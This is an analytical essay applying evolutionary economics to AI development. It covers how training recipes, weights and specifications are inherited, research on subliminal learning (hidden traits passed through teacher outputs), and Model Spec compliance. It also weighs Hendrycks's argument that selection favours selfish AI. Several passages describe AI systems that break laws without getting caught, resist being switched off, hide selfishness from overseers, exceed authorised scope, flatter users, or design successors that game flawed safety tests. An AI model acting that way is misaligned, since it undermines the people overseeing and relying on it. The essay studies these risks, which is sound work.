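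### Do recipes last long enough for selection?

Market selection takes time, and AI companies rarely keep a recipe for long. Suppose two laboratories start at equal size, and one has a better recipe that lets it double in size every year while the other doesn't grow. Its share of the market is about 52 per cent after seven weeks and about 59 per cent after six months. If both laboratories then replace their recipes, selection has done little to spread the better one, even though the growth advantage was far larger than those found in most industries.

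Laboratory staff do nearly all the sorting of recipes, discarding versions that do badly in trial runs. They choose which changes to try and what counts as success, so this is closer to search than to market selection. Habits of search may last long enough for markets to select among them. Hugging Face argues that teams that train a new model every quarter improve much faster than teams that train one a year, citing Qwen and DeepSeek as examples. If so, fast companies could outgrow slower ones over several generations of models. But Hugging Face chose those examples because they had succeeded, and fast teams that failed would be easy to miss.

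AI systems now do part of the research, such as writing code for experiments, which may make recipes obsolete even sooner. In October 2025 OpenAI said it aimed to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In the evolutionary theory's terms, AI systems that help with research add variation, because a laboratory can try more changes in the same time. A laboratory that uses them will probably also put more of its know-how in writing, since staff have to give the systems instructions and can save a record of everything the systems try. That would make the laboratory's practices easier to study and copy. But if the systems also start deciding which experiments to run and when to stop them, the laboratory's habits of search could begin to change as quickly as its recipes.

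## Are model weights and specifications inherited like routines?

Unlike routines, model weights can be copied exactly, but a new flagship model may inherit none of its predecessor's weights. Specifications, the documents that describe how developers want their models to behave, are just as easy to copy, but models follow them only partly. The closest thing to an inherited routine in AI development is the training recipe, along with the search habits staff used to develop it.

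### Weights as exact copies

A model's weights are numbers in a file, so anyone with the file can copy them exactly. A file that nobody opens for ten years also still holds the same model, whereas the Indian weaving mills lost about 7 per cent of their new practices a year.

People can copy model weights, like routines, without understanding how they work. Intel copies its factories down to the wall paint because it can't always tell which details matter. A developer who downloads a model likewise copies billions of numbers whose individual effects nobody knows. The download gives the developer a working model but not the know-how to train a better one.

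Weights fit Hodgson's definition of a routine as a disposition quite well, because they determine how a model would respond to a question even if nobody ever asks it. Variation comes from what developers do to their copies. They can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new examples, or merge it with another, for instance by averaging the two sets of weights. They can also compress it by storing each weight less precisely. This shrinks a model with 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality. The original is unchanged, so errors needn't build up as they do when firms copy from other copies.

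### Family trees of open models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Developers who upload a model there can tag it with the model they started from, and these tags link models into family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 146 descendants over five generations. Some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

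Laufer and colleagues measured family resemblance by comparing the labels attached to fine-tuned models, such as their licence, languages and task. Related models shared more labels than random pairs did, but siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent) were more alike than parent and child.

Random changes would produce the opposite result, because two sets of changes separate siblings and only one separates a child from its parent. Suppose we describe each model by a list of numbers, and each child differs from the parent by a shared change $d$ and a random change of its own, whose average squared size is $v$. The average squared distance is then $|d|^2+v$ between parent and child, and $2v$ between siblings. Siblings are therefore closer to each other than to their parent only if the shared change is larger than the typical random change, so that $|d|^2$ is greater than $v$.

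The changes mostly went in one direction. Child models had a different licence from their parents in 15 per cent of about 320,000 parent–child pairs, and the change was typically from a restrictive company licence to a permissive one. Laufer and colleagues found a single ordering of the 20 most common licences that accounted for 84 per cent of these changes. Descendants also tended to list fewer languages and to shift towards English, and their documentation was about half as long as their parents'.

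This looks like the directed search that Nelson contrasted with blind mutation, but labels are a poor substitute for weights. A developer can change a licence label without changing the model, sometimes in breach of the parent's licence. About 30 per cent of derived models also have documentation marked as automatically generated, so sibling models may look alike partly because the same software wrote their documentation. The study therefore shows more about how developers adapt and label models than about how faithfully models inherit behaviour.

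It also measures variation rather than selection. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts downloads instead of models and finds that licences allowing any use are losing share to licences with rules on acceptable use. Both results can be right, because developers may loosen the licences of the models they adapt while users download more models from companies that impose rules. In the same count, fine-tuned models account for 21 per cent of downloads and compressed models for 4 per cent.

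None of this evidence covers closed models, whose makers don't publish the weights or a full account of which model came from which. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* contain a few clues. The company's o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3, so the two shared weights. GPT-5.3-Codex combined the "training stacks" of two earlier lines, which sounds more like combining recipes than sharing weights. OpenAI doesn't say in the entries for GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol whether training began from an older model's weights.

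### Copying a model through its answers

A company can copy some of a model's behavior without access to the model's weights. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. They can use the teacher's finished text or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, which contain more information. Training on text resembles a firm's imitation of a rival, because the text shows what the teacher does but not the dispositions behind it.

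In 2025 Alex Cloud and co-authors found that a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs can acquire traits those outputs do not visibly show. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student often named the owl as its favourite animal, though it had never seen the instruction. They called this subliminal learning and concluded that it requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model.

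A toy model with two weights shows why the starting point matters. Let its output on an input $x$ be $w\cdot x$, and suppose the teacher's weights have moved by $d$ from the starting point it shares with the student. Their outputs on $x$ then differ by $d\cdot x$. To narrow the gap, a training step of size $\eta$ moves the student's weights by $\eta(d\cdot x)x$. The part of this movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

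$$d\cdot\eta(d\cdot x)x=\eta(d\cdot x)^2,$$

which is never negative. A small training step therefore can't take the student further from the teacher, however irrelevant the input is to the trait.

If $d$ is (2, 1), $x$ is (1, 3) and $\eta$ is 0.1, the student's weights move by (0.5, 1.5). On a different input, (1, 0), the teacher's output had risen by 2, and the student's now rises by 0.5 without any training on that input. But on (1, −1), the teacher's output had risen by 1 and the student's falls by 1, so some traits may not pass to the student. A student with unrelated starting weights has no such guarantee, because the gap between the two outputs then depends on more than $d$.

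In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the base-model condition on small models. They compared students of a biased teacher with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives the share of students that were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control was, and the median gain among those students. The models in every row but the last are versions of Pythia, a family of models made for research.

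| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect doesn't require a shared base model, but it is many times stronger with one. Other researchers had reported stronger transfer between model families through ordinary prose, which later work attributed to faint hints of the trait left in the text. Tang and colleagues also found that much of the effect in Pythia came from how often each number appeared. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer remained in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent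 in OLMo.

### How robust is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, replicated the effect but thought it fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, transfer was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

The student's inherited preference also depended on context. One student was fine-tuned with a standing instruction that it was ChatGPT. Under the same instruction, 98 per cent of its answers mentioned the teacher's favourite animal, the wolf. When it was told instead that it was Qwen, 1 per cent did. Routines also depend on familiar signals, but few firms would forget a practice because they changed their name.

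*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected part of this result. When the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was adjusted separately for each size of add-on, the smallest add-ons passed on the trait best. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights needed far more data to pass on the trait. Tang and colleagues did pass on a trait by training all the weights of a small model, so "artifact" is too strong a word, though the effect is clearly sensitive to how developers train the student.

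*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also offers a plausible account of the mechanism. An instruction to love cats shifts the model's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns a similar shift. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the trait from its behaviour. When the researchers couldn't make a model favour an animal by adding the shift directly, the preference for that animal didn't pass to students either. Different models represent the same idea with different directions, which would explain why transfer between them is weak.

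Even when subliminal learning works, the copies are imprecise. In experiments with 30 colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes came to prefer a colour similar to the teacher's favourite. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the animal experiments can't show whether a student has acquired a love of owls or just the idea of owls.

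Skills can also pass from one model to another. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy, then fine-tuned student models on its answers to ordinary questions. A student with the same base model got better at counting, though it stayed far below the teacher. A student with a different base model scored 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for its control. According to *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers can pass on a trait without using the teacher's text. That study used a biased model only to score a student's attempts.

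The weak transfer between base models is the most important finding for heredity between companies. A company that trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model may acquire many of the rival's visible skills, but this evidence suggests it would acquire little of what the answers don't show.

### What OpenAI keeps and rewrites

OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024 and rewrote it in February 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed both versions, noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the entire document's structure had changed. Later revisions were narrower.

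| Revision | Main changes |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | New top level of authority; rules for agents that act on a user's behalf |
| October 2025 | More on mental health; a section on users' ties to other people |
| December 2025 | Principles for users under 18 |
| August 2026 | A section on being clear about capabilities and limits; old guidance removed |

Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects such announcements, lists another revision, dated 29 October 2026, with guidance on core values, human oversight and memory.

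The Model Spec's aims changed less than its rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives three goals: to release models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect the company's licence to operate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats them five months later. Both also rely on a chain of command to rank conflicting instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

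OpenAI staff can remove a rule from the Model Spec once it has lost its purpose, whereas the gun crews in Hodgson's example kept pausing for horses that were no longer there. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The Spec used to advise models to show their working before answering a hard calculation. Newer models learn this in training, and the August 2026 revision dropped guidance meant for models that didn't reason first.

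Anthropic's constitution changed more abruptly. In January 2026 the company replaced its 2023 list of principles with a long document that explains the reasoning behind its priorities. Anthropic had adapted some of the 2023 principles from rules that DeepMind wrote for its Sparrow chatbot, which shows how easily the text of a specification passes between companies.

### How closely models follow their specifications

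Winter distinguished a nominal routine, the written procedure, from the true one, which is what people do. A specification is a nominal routine, and the model's behaviour is the true one. The two can differ greatly. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, although sycophancy was against the Model Spec.

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, wrote 20 test questions for each statement in three companies' specifications and asked each company's own model to judge its answers. Anthropic's models complied 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. They used the 2023 constitution for Anthropic and the Sparrow rules for Google, so the documents differ in age and difficulty. The judges could also apply the specifications too literally. They marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, because the Model Spec allowed only generic advice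 in an emergency.

Anthropic's models also followed OpenAI's specification better overall than OpenAI's own models did. High compliance alone therefore doesn't show that the specification caused the behaviour. A model can match a document for unrelated reasons, just as two shops can have the same refund rule because both read it in a trade magazine.

OpenAI has published its own compliance rates.

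| Model | Compliance with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The rise in compliance is probably real, but the test compares older models with rules that OpenAI wrote later. OpenAI says that when training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, it may adjust either one, so compliance can improve because staff have changed the document. OpenAI made a similar concession about its early results in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, though it credited most of the gain to better training.

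Outsiders have trouble checking whether a model follows its specification. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex covers data destruction but doesn't clearly test whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should.

### What passes to the next flagship

The table compares weights and specifications with the training recipes of the previous section.

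| | Weights | Specification | Training recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of copying | Exact, unless developers compress them | Exact as text, partial in behaviour | Good for code and settings, poor for judgement |
| Source of variation | Fine-tuning, merging, compression | Revisions after complaints, incidents and new products | Trial runs and deliberate redesign |
| Effect on success | Direct, since they determine what the model does | Not known | Developer differences explain 14–18% of variation in performance |
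| Who decides what is kept | Developers who choose a base model; companies that retire old ones | Company staff | Laboratory staff |

Weights are the best replicators of the three, and the comparison with heredity works well among open models. Developers copy a base model, change it and pass it on, and the ancestor remains available. But in Nelson and Winter's theory, a routine outlasts a firm's individual products, whereas weights belong to a particular product. If a laboratory trains its next flagship from scratch, it starts with new random weights, and the old ones contribute nothing directly. Moonshot, for example, took much of Kimi K2's design from DeepSeek-V3 but trained its own weights. The design and the methods survive in such cases, as routines would.

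Distillation could restore inheritance between model generations, because a laboratory can train its new model partly on the old one's answers. The new model should acquire skills that staff test for this way. It should acquire hidden preferences only weakly if it starts from new weights, though the most detailed evidence, from Tang and colleagues, comes from small models.

Sorting among weights also doesn't require any firm to grow or close. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and later announced the retirement of o3 and GPT-4.5 because few people used them. Managers made that choice, influenced by users. Managers can delete a single sentence from a specification or step from a recipe, but they can't edit weights this way because nobody can read off what each number does. They can train the model further or choose another, but whichever model they keep may have traits that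 nobody tested for.

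## What does the theory's record imply for Darwinian arguments about AI?

The theory's record supports the claim that competition can make some traits more common among AI systems, but it gives little support to general predictions about which traits those will be. Evolutionary economists got their best results when they specified the conditions that mattered and then measured them, and writers on AI evolution have only begun to do this.

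### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among companies and armies will probably produce AI systems with selfish traits. His premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

Hendrycks bases the first premise on three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. AI systems must differ from one another, later systems must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. He thinks AI meets all three easily. Even a model trained from scratch resembles older models, because developers reuse architectures and data.

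His second premise rests partly on examples. In one, a company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while another company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will want agents like it. Hendrycks expects systems that are hard to switch off, or that only seem useful, to spread in the same way. The systems need not intend any of this. He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others.

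Hendrycks argues that Darwinian reasoning applies to AI even though people choose which systems to build, because competition largely dictates their choices. Hendrycks sees no useful difference between natural selection and a manager picking the more competitive system because the company would otherwise lose business.

This is close to Nelson and Winter's theory, but Hendrycks doesn't cite their 1982 book. He cites a paper by Nelson alone, which supports him only in part. In the working-paper version, *Evolutionary Social Science and Universal Darwinism* (2005), Nelson welcomes a broad theory of variation and selection that covers both biology and culture, but he warns social scientists against importing the details of biological evolution. He points out that people in technology and business pursue fairly clear goals and consciously try to improve things. Nelson's paper fits Hendrycks's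 first premise much better than the second, which draws on examples of lions that kill their rivals' cubs and cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their young.

### Companies that keep people in charge

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses competition to argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government even if no AI system seeks power. In its account, companies that insist on strict human oversight would make slower and worse decisions than companies that leave decisions to AI. Anyone who resists the pressure to hand over decisions would "eventually be displaced by those who do not".

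The evidence on firms suggests that displacement alone would be slow. Suppose AI makes a company 10 per cent more productive and it therefore grows 1 percentage point a year faster, as in the section on market selection. If companies that use AI this way start with half the market, they will need about 70 years to reach two thirds. A company that keeps people in charge at a modest cost could therefore probably survive for decades. The advantage from AI could be far larger than 10 per cent, however, and displacement would then be much faster.

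Copying can spread AI much faster than selection among firms. Most productivity growth takes place inside existing firms, and managers who see a rival succeed with AI can adopt it within months. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to change by copying, so the evidence on firms doesn't undermine most of their argument. It does make the outcome look less inevitable, because managers choose whether to copy a rival, and a government can restrict that choice.

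Kulveit and colleagues give a clearer condition in their account of culture. They argue that harmful ideologies have had limited effects because an ideology needs people to spread it, and communities that it damages badly tend to lose out to others. If AI systems could spread ideas among themselves, that limit would disappear. Their early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. But they add that companies now usually modify their public models to prevent this, so people still decide whether the pattern spreads.

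*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind and points out that they all assume technical progress in AI will continue without interruption.

### The comparison with dogs

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* by comparing AI systems to domesticated animals. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient. They call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Developers decide which models to train, release and retire, so today's AI is also domesticated in this sense.

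Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses a minimal definition, which covers breeding, to show that selection applies to AI, but his prediction that AI systems will be selfish comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. They also stress that domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe, since people have bred some dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for killing. They agree that AI systems could be very dangerous if they went feral, meaning that they began to copy themselves and compete without human control.

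Boudry and Friederich cite Nelson and Winter's book once, in a list of works that compare markets with evolution, and name only Nelson as its author. Neither side of this dispute uses the findings on how fast better firms grow or how well practices survive copying.

In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry complains that writers on AI risk neglect evolution. Many of them rely instead on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep itself running and gain power. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he calls that argument weak and speculative, but regards Darwinian selection as a proven way of producing selfish creatures. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich. It argues that users' preferences select for AI systems that flatter people, so the more likely danger is that a chatbot will confirm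 someone's unrealistic beliefs.

However, flattery doesn't help decide between the two sides, because Hendrycks also predicted it. He listed appearing useful among the traits that would help a system spread, and warned that developers' methods could reward models for telling users what they want to hear. A better test would use a trait the two sides disagree about, such as resisting being switched off.

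### Breeders have to notice the trait

Economists found that competition favours profit maximisers only under certain conditions. Domestication likewise works only if breeders can tell which animals have the trait they want. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit, but they can do this only if they recognise the signs.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this problem. In the model, good behaviour towards people slows an AI system's spread, but people can compensate by giving more resources to the systems they prefer. If they target those resources too inaccurately, selection favours systems with no alignment at all.

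A simpler example shows why there is a threshold. Suppose that every month a selfish system makes 100 copies of itself and a helpful one makes 95. People add 20 copies of any system they judge to be helpful. If they judge correctly 60 per cent of the time, a helpful system ends up with 95 + 12 = 107 copies on average and a selfish one with 100 + 8 = 108. The selfish systems spread faster, although people are trying to breed helpful ones. At 70 per cent accuracy the figures are 109 and 106, and the helpful systems win. In general, if good behaviour costs $c$ copies and the reward is $b$ copies, people's accuracy must exceed

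$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{c}{2b}.$$

With these numbers the threshold is 62.5 per cent. If good behaviour costs more than the reward, even perfect judgement is not enough.

This counts against Hendrycks's general claim, because selection favours helpful systems whenever people judge systems accurately enough. But it also weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's replies to their critics, who had objected that a clever system could hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish, so the objection assumes what it should explain. They add that they have seen no good reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. In the example, though, selfish systems spread without hiding anything, because people often misjudge them.

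One of Boudry and Friederich's own examples shows that breeders can control reproduction completely and still get traits they didn't choose. Breeders improved crops for centuries without understanding heredity, and varieties of potato often turned poisonous. Similarly, nobody can read a model's traits from its weights, so developers have to rely on tests, which can miss things.

### When harming a rival pays

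In the section on profit maximisers, a firm could get ahead of its rival by giving up some of its own profit if the rival lost more. Suppose two AI developers are deciding how thoroughly to test their next models. The table gives their profits in billions of dollars.

| | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both test fully | 10 | 10 |
| A cuts testing, B tests fully | 9 | 6 |
| Both cut testing | 5 | 5 |

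If A cared only about its own profit, it would always test fully, because it loses a billion dollars by cutting testing, whatever B does. But if A cuts testing while B doesn't, A ends up 3 billion dollars ahead of B. If investors and engineers move to whichever developer is ahead, A will grow and B will have to cut testing too. Both will then earn half of what they would have earned if both had tested fully.

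This supports the fear, shared by Hendrycks and by Kulveit and colleagues, that competition can push developers into choices that are bad for everyone, but only under two conditions. Growth must depend on being ahead of rivals, which is less likely if every developer with a decent profit can raise money. Careless testing must also hurt the rival more than the careless developer.

The second condition often fails in aviation, which is Boudry and Friederich's best example of competition making a technology safer. Passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe. Pan Am had to pay large legal settlements after the bombing of one of its flights over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and this contributed to its bankruptcy. If A's careless model caused accidents that cost A 5 billion more, A would earn 4 billion and B 6 billion, so cutting would no longer put A ahead. Whether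 AI develops like aviation therefore depends partly on who pays for accidents, which liability laws can change.

### What counts as selfish

The dispute over routines lasted so long because economists could not agree on what to count. Hendrycks's use of "selfish" has a similar problem. He applies the word to an AI system that pretends to be good until it is powerful, but also to one that automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no concept of a human. If every system that spreads by replacing workers is selfish, the prediction that selfish systems will spread is true almost by definition. The prediction then gives little evidence about whether those systems will deceive anyone or resist being switched off.

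Boudry and Friederich have a measurement problem too, because they say intelligent choice can direct selection to varying degrees but give no way to measure the degree. An engineer who picks the version of an AI system with the highest user ratings has chosen deliberately, but may know nothing about that version's other traits. Either side of the debate could count this case as support.

AI researchers can avoid this difficulty more easily than economists could. They can give two models the same test, repeat it thousands of times, and store the weights so that others can check the result. Kulveit and colleagues make a start by proposing measures of human influence, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems.

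### Trends that both sides already knew

Nelson and Winter's growth simulation matched American economic trends, but models with quite different assumptions about firms matched them too, so the match doesn't show which assumptions are right. Hendrycks faces the same difficulty when he argues that competition has been eroding safety. In 1997, IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems taught themselves from data, and their designers understood them less well. But engineers would have adopted the new methods even if the world had only one laboratory, because the methods worked better. The loss of transparency therefore can't show how much competition contributed to it.

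Boudry and Friederich's examples are also a weak basis for forecasting. They note that some critics expected competition to make nuclear power more dangerous, but it has become one of the safest sources of energy. Nuclear power and aviation are enough to refute the claim that competition always erodes safety. But Boudry and Friederich chose two heavily regulated industries that were already known to have good safety records. They acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well.

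Evolutionary economists did better with technological regimes, where they predicted the effects of certain conditions in advance and were partly right. Hendrycks says selection will be stronger if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, and if competition is intense. A researcher could use these conditions in the same way, to make predictions about particular markets. For example, flattery should increase faster in companion chatbots, where the user who enjoys the flattery also decides whether to keep paying, than in coding tools, where flattery doesn't fix a program that fails to run.

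### Measuring selection among AI developers

The method economists use to split up productivity growth would also work for a trait of AI models. Imagine a test that scores a model by the fraction of trials in which it goes beyond what its user authorised. Two developers have equal market shares, and their models score 0.20 and 0.40. Later their market shares are 0.4 and 0.6, and their models score 0.30 and 0.50. The average score, weighted by market share, has risen from 0.30 to 0.42.

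| Part | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Change inside developers | 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Selection between developers | (−0.10) × (−0.1) + 0.10 × 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Cross term | 0.10 × (−0.1) + 0.10 × 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.12 |

Market selection accounts for a sixth of the rise in this invented case. The rest happened because both developers changed their models.

Hendrycks supports Lewontin's conditions with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait changes. Applied here, it gives the same split:

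$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

Here $z$ is a developer's score, $w$ is the factor by which its share grows, and bars denote averages. The first term is selection, which is 0.02 in the example. The second is the change inside developers, including the cross term, which is 0.10. Like the accounting identity behind Solow's results, the equation holds whatever causes the changes. If both developers had lowered their scores by 0.10 instead, selection would still have contributed 0.02, but the average would have fallen by 0.08. Showing that selection favours a trait therefore doesn't show that the trait will become more common.

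A small selection term does not prove Hendrycks wrong either. The first developer may have raised its score because it saw customers leaving for a rival whose model took more liberties and finished more tasks. Competition would then also have caused part of the change inside developers. To find out, a researcher would need the developers' records of which versions they tested, which they rejected, and why.

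The shares would be better measured by the number of tasks given to each model than by the number of users, because counting users would give a person who asks for a recipe as much weight as a company that runs a thousand agents. The researcher would also have to run the same test on the versions that customers used at both dates, and include developers that entered or left the market. Even then, the second developer might have gained customers because it charged less. Developers could settle that by giving randomly chosen customers versions that differ only in this trait and seeing which versions they keep using.

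### How far evidence about firms applies to AI

Selection could be much stronger among AI systems than among firms. A good factory takes years to expand and loses some of its practices along the way, but a developer can run another exact copy of a model whenever it has a spare chip. Suppose a type of system starts as one in a million and grows 10 per cent faster than the rest in each period. After 72 periods it is still less than a thousandth of the population, but after 145 it is half. Those 145 periods would last longer than most industries if each were a year, but only about six days if each were an hour.

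In today's market, developers rather than models decide how many copies of each model to run. There are also few leading developers, so one company's decision can matter more than any gradual shift in market shares.

Developers can also hold a product back. Suppose a developer shelves a planned release because internal tests show that the new model doesn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. This looks like domestication, since staff found an unwanted trait and stopped the model from spreading. But they could act only because a test revealed the trait, and one such decision wouldn't show what the developer would do if a rival released a similar model and began to take its customers.

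Evidence about firms will be a poorer guide to AI if AI systems take over more of their own development. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will decide at first which systems get computing power. It also predicts that as AI systems design more of their successors, future traits will depend partly on which systems are good at producing and spreading descendants. Boudry and Friederich think such systems would plan their own evolution, so selection still wouldn't be blind.

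Planning offers little reassurance if the goal is wrong. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares natural selection with evolution directed by intelligent agents. Natural selection can be extremely slow when the better-adapted type starts out rare, as in the example above. An agent that recognises the better type can switch to it at once. But if the agent uses the wrong measure of success, its intelligence leads it to a bad result faster. An AI system that designed its successors to score well on a flawed safety test could produce unsafe models in a few generations, even without competition between companies.
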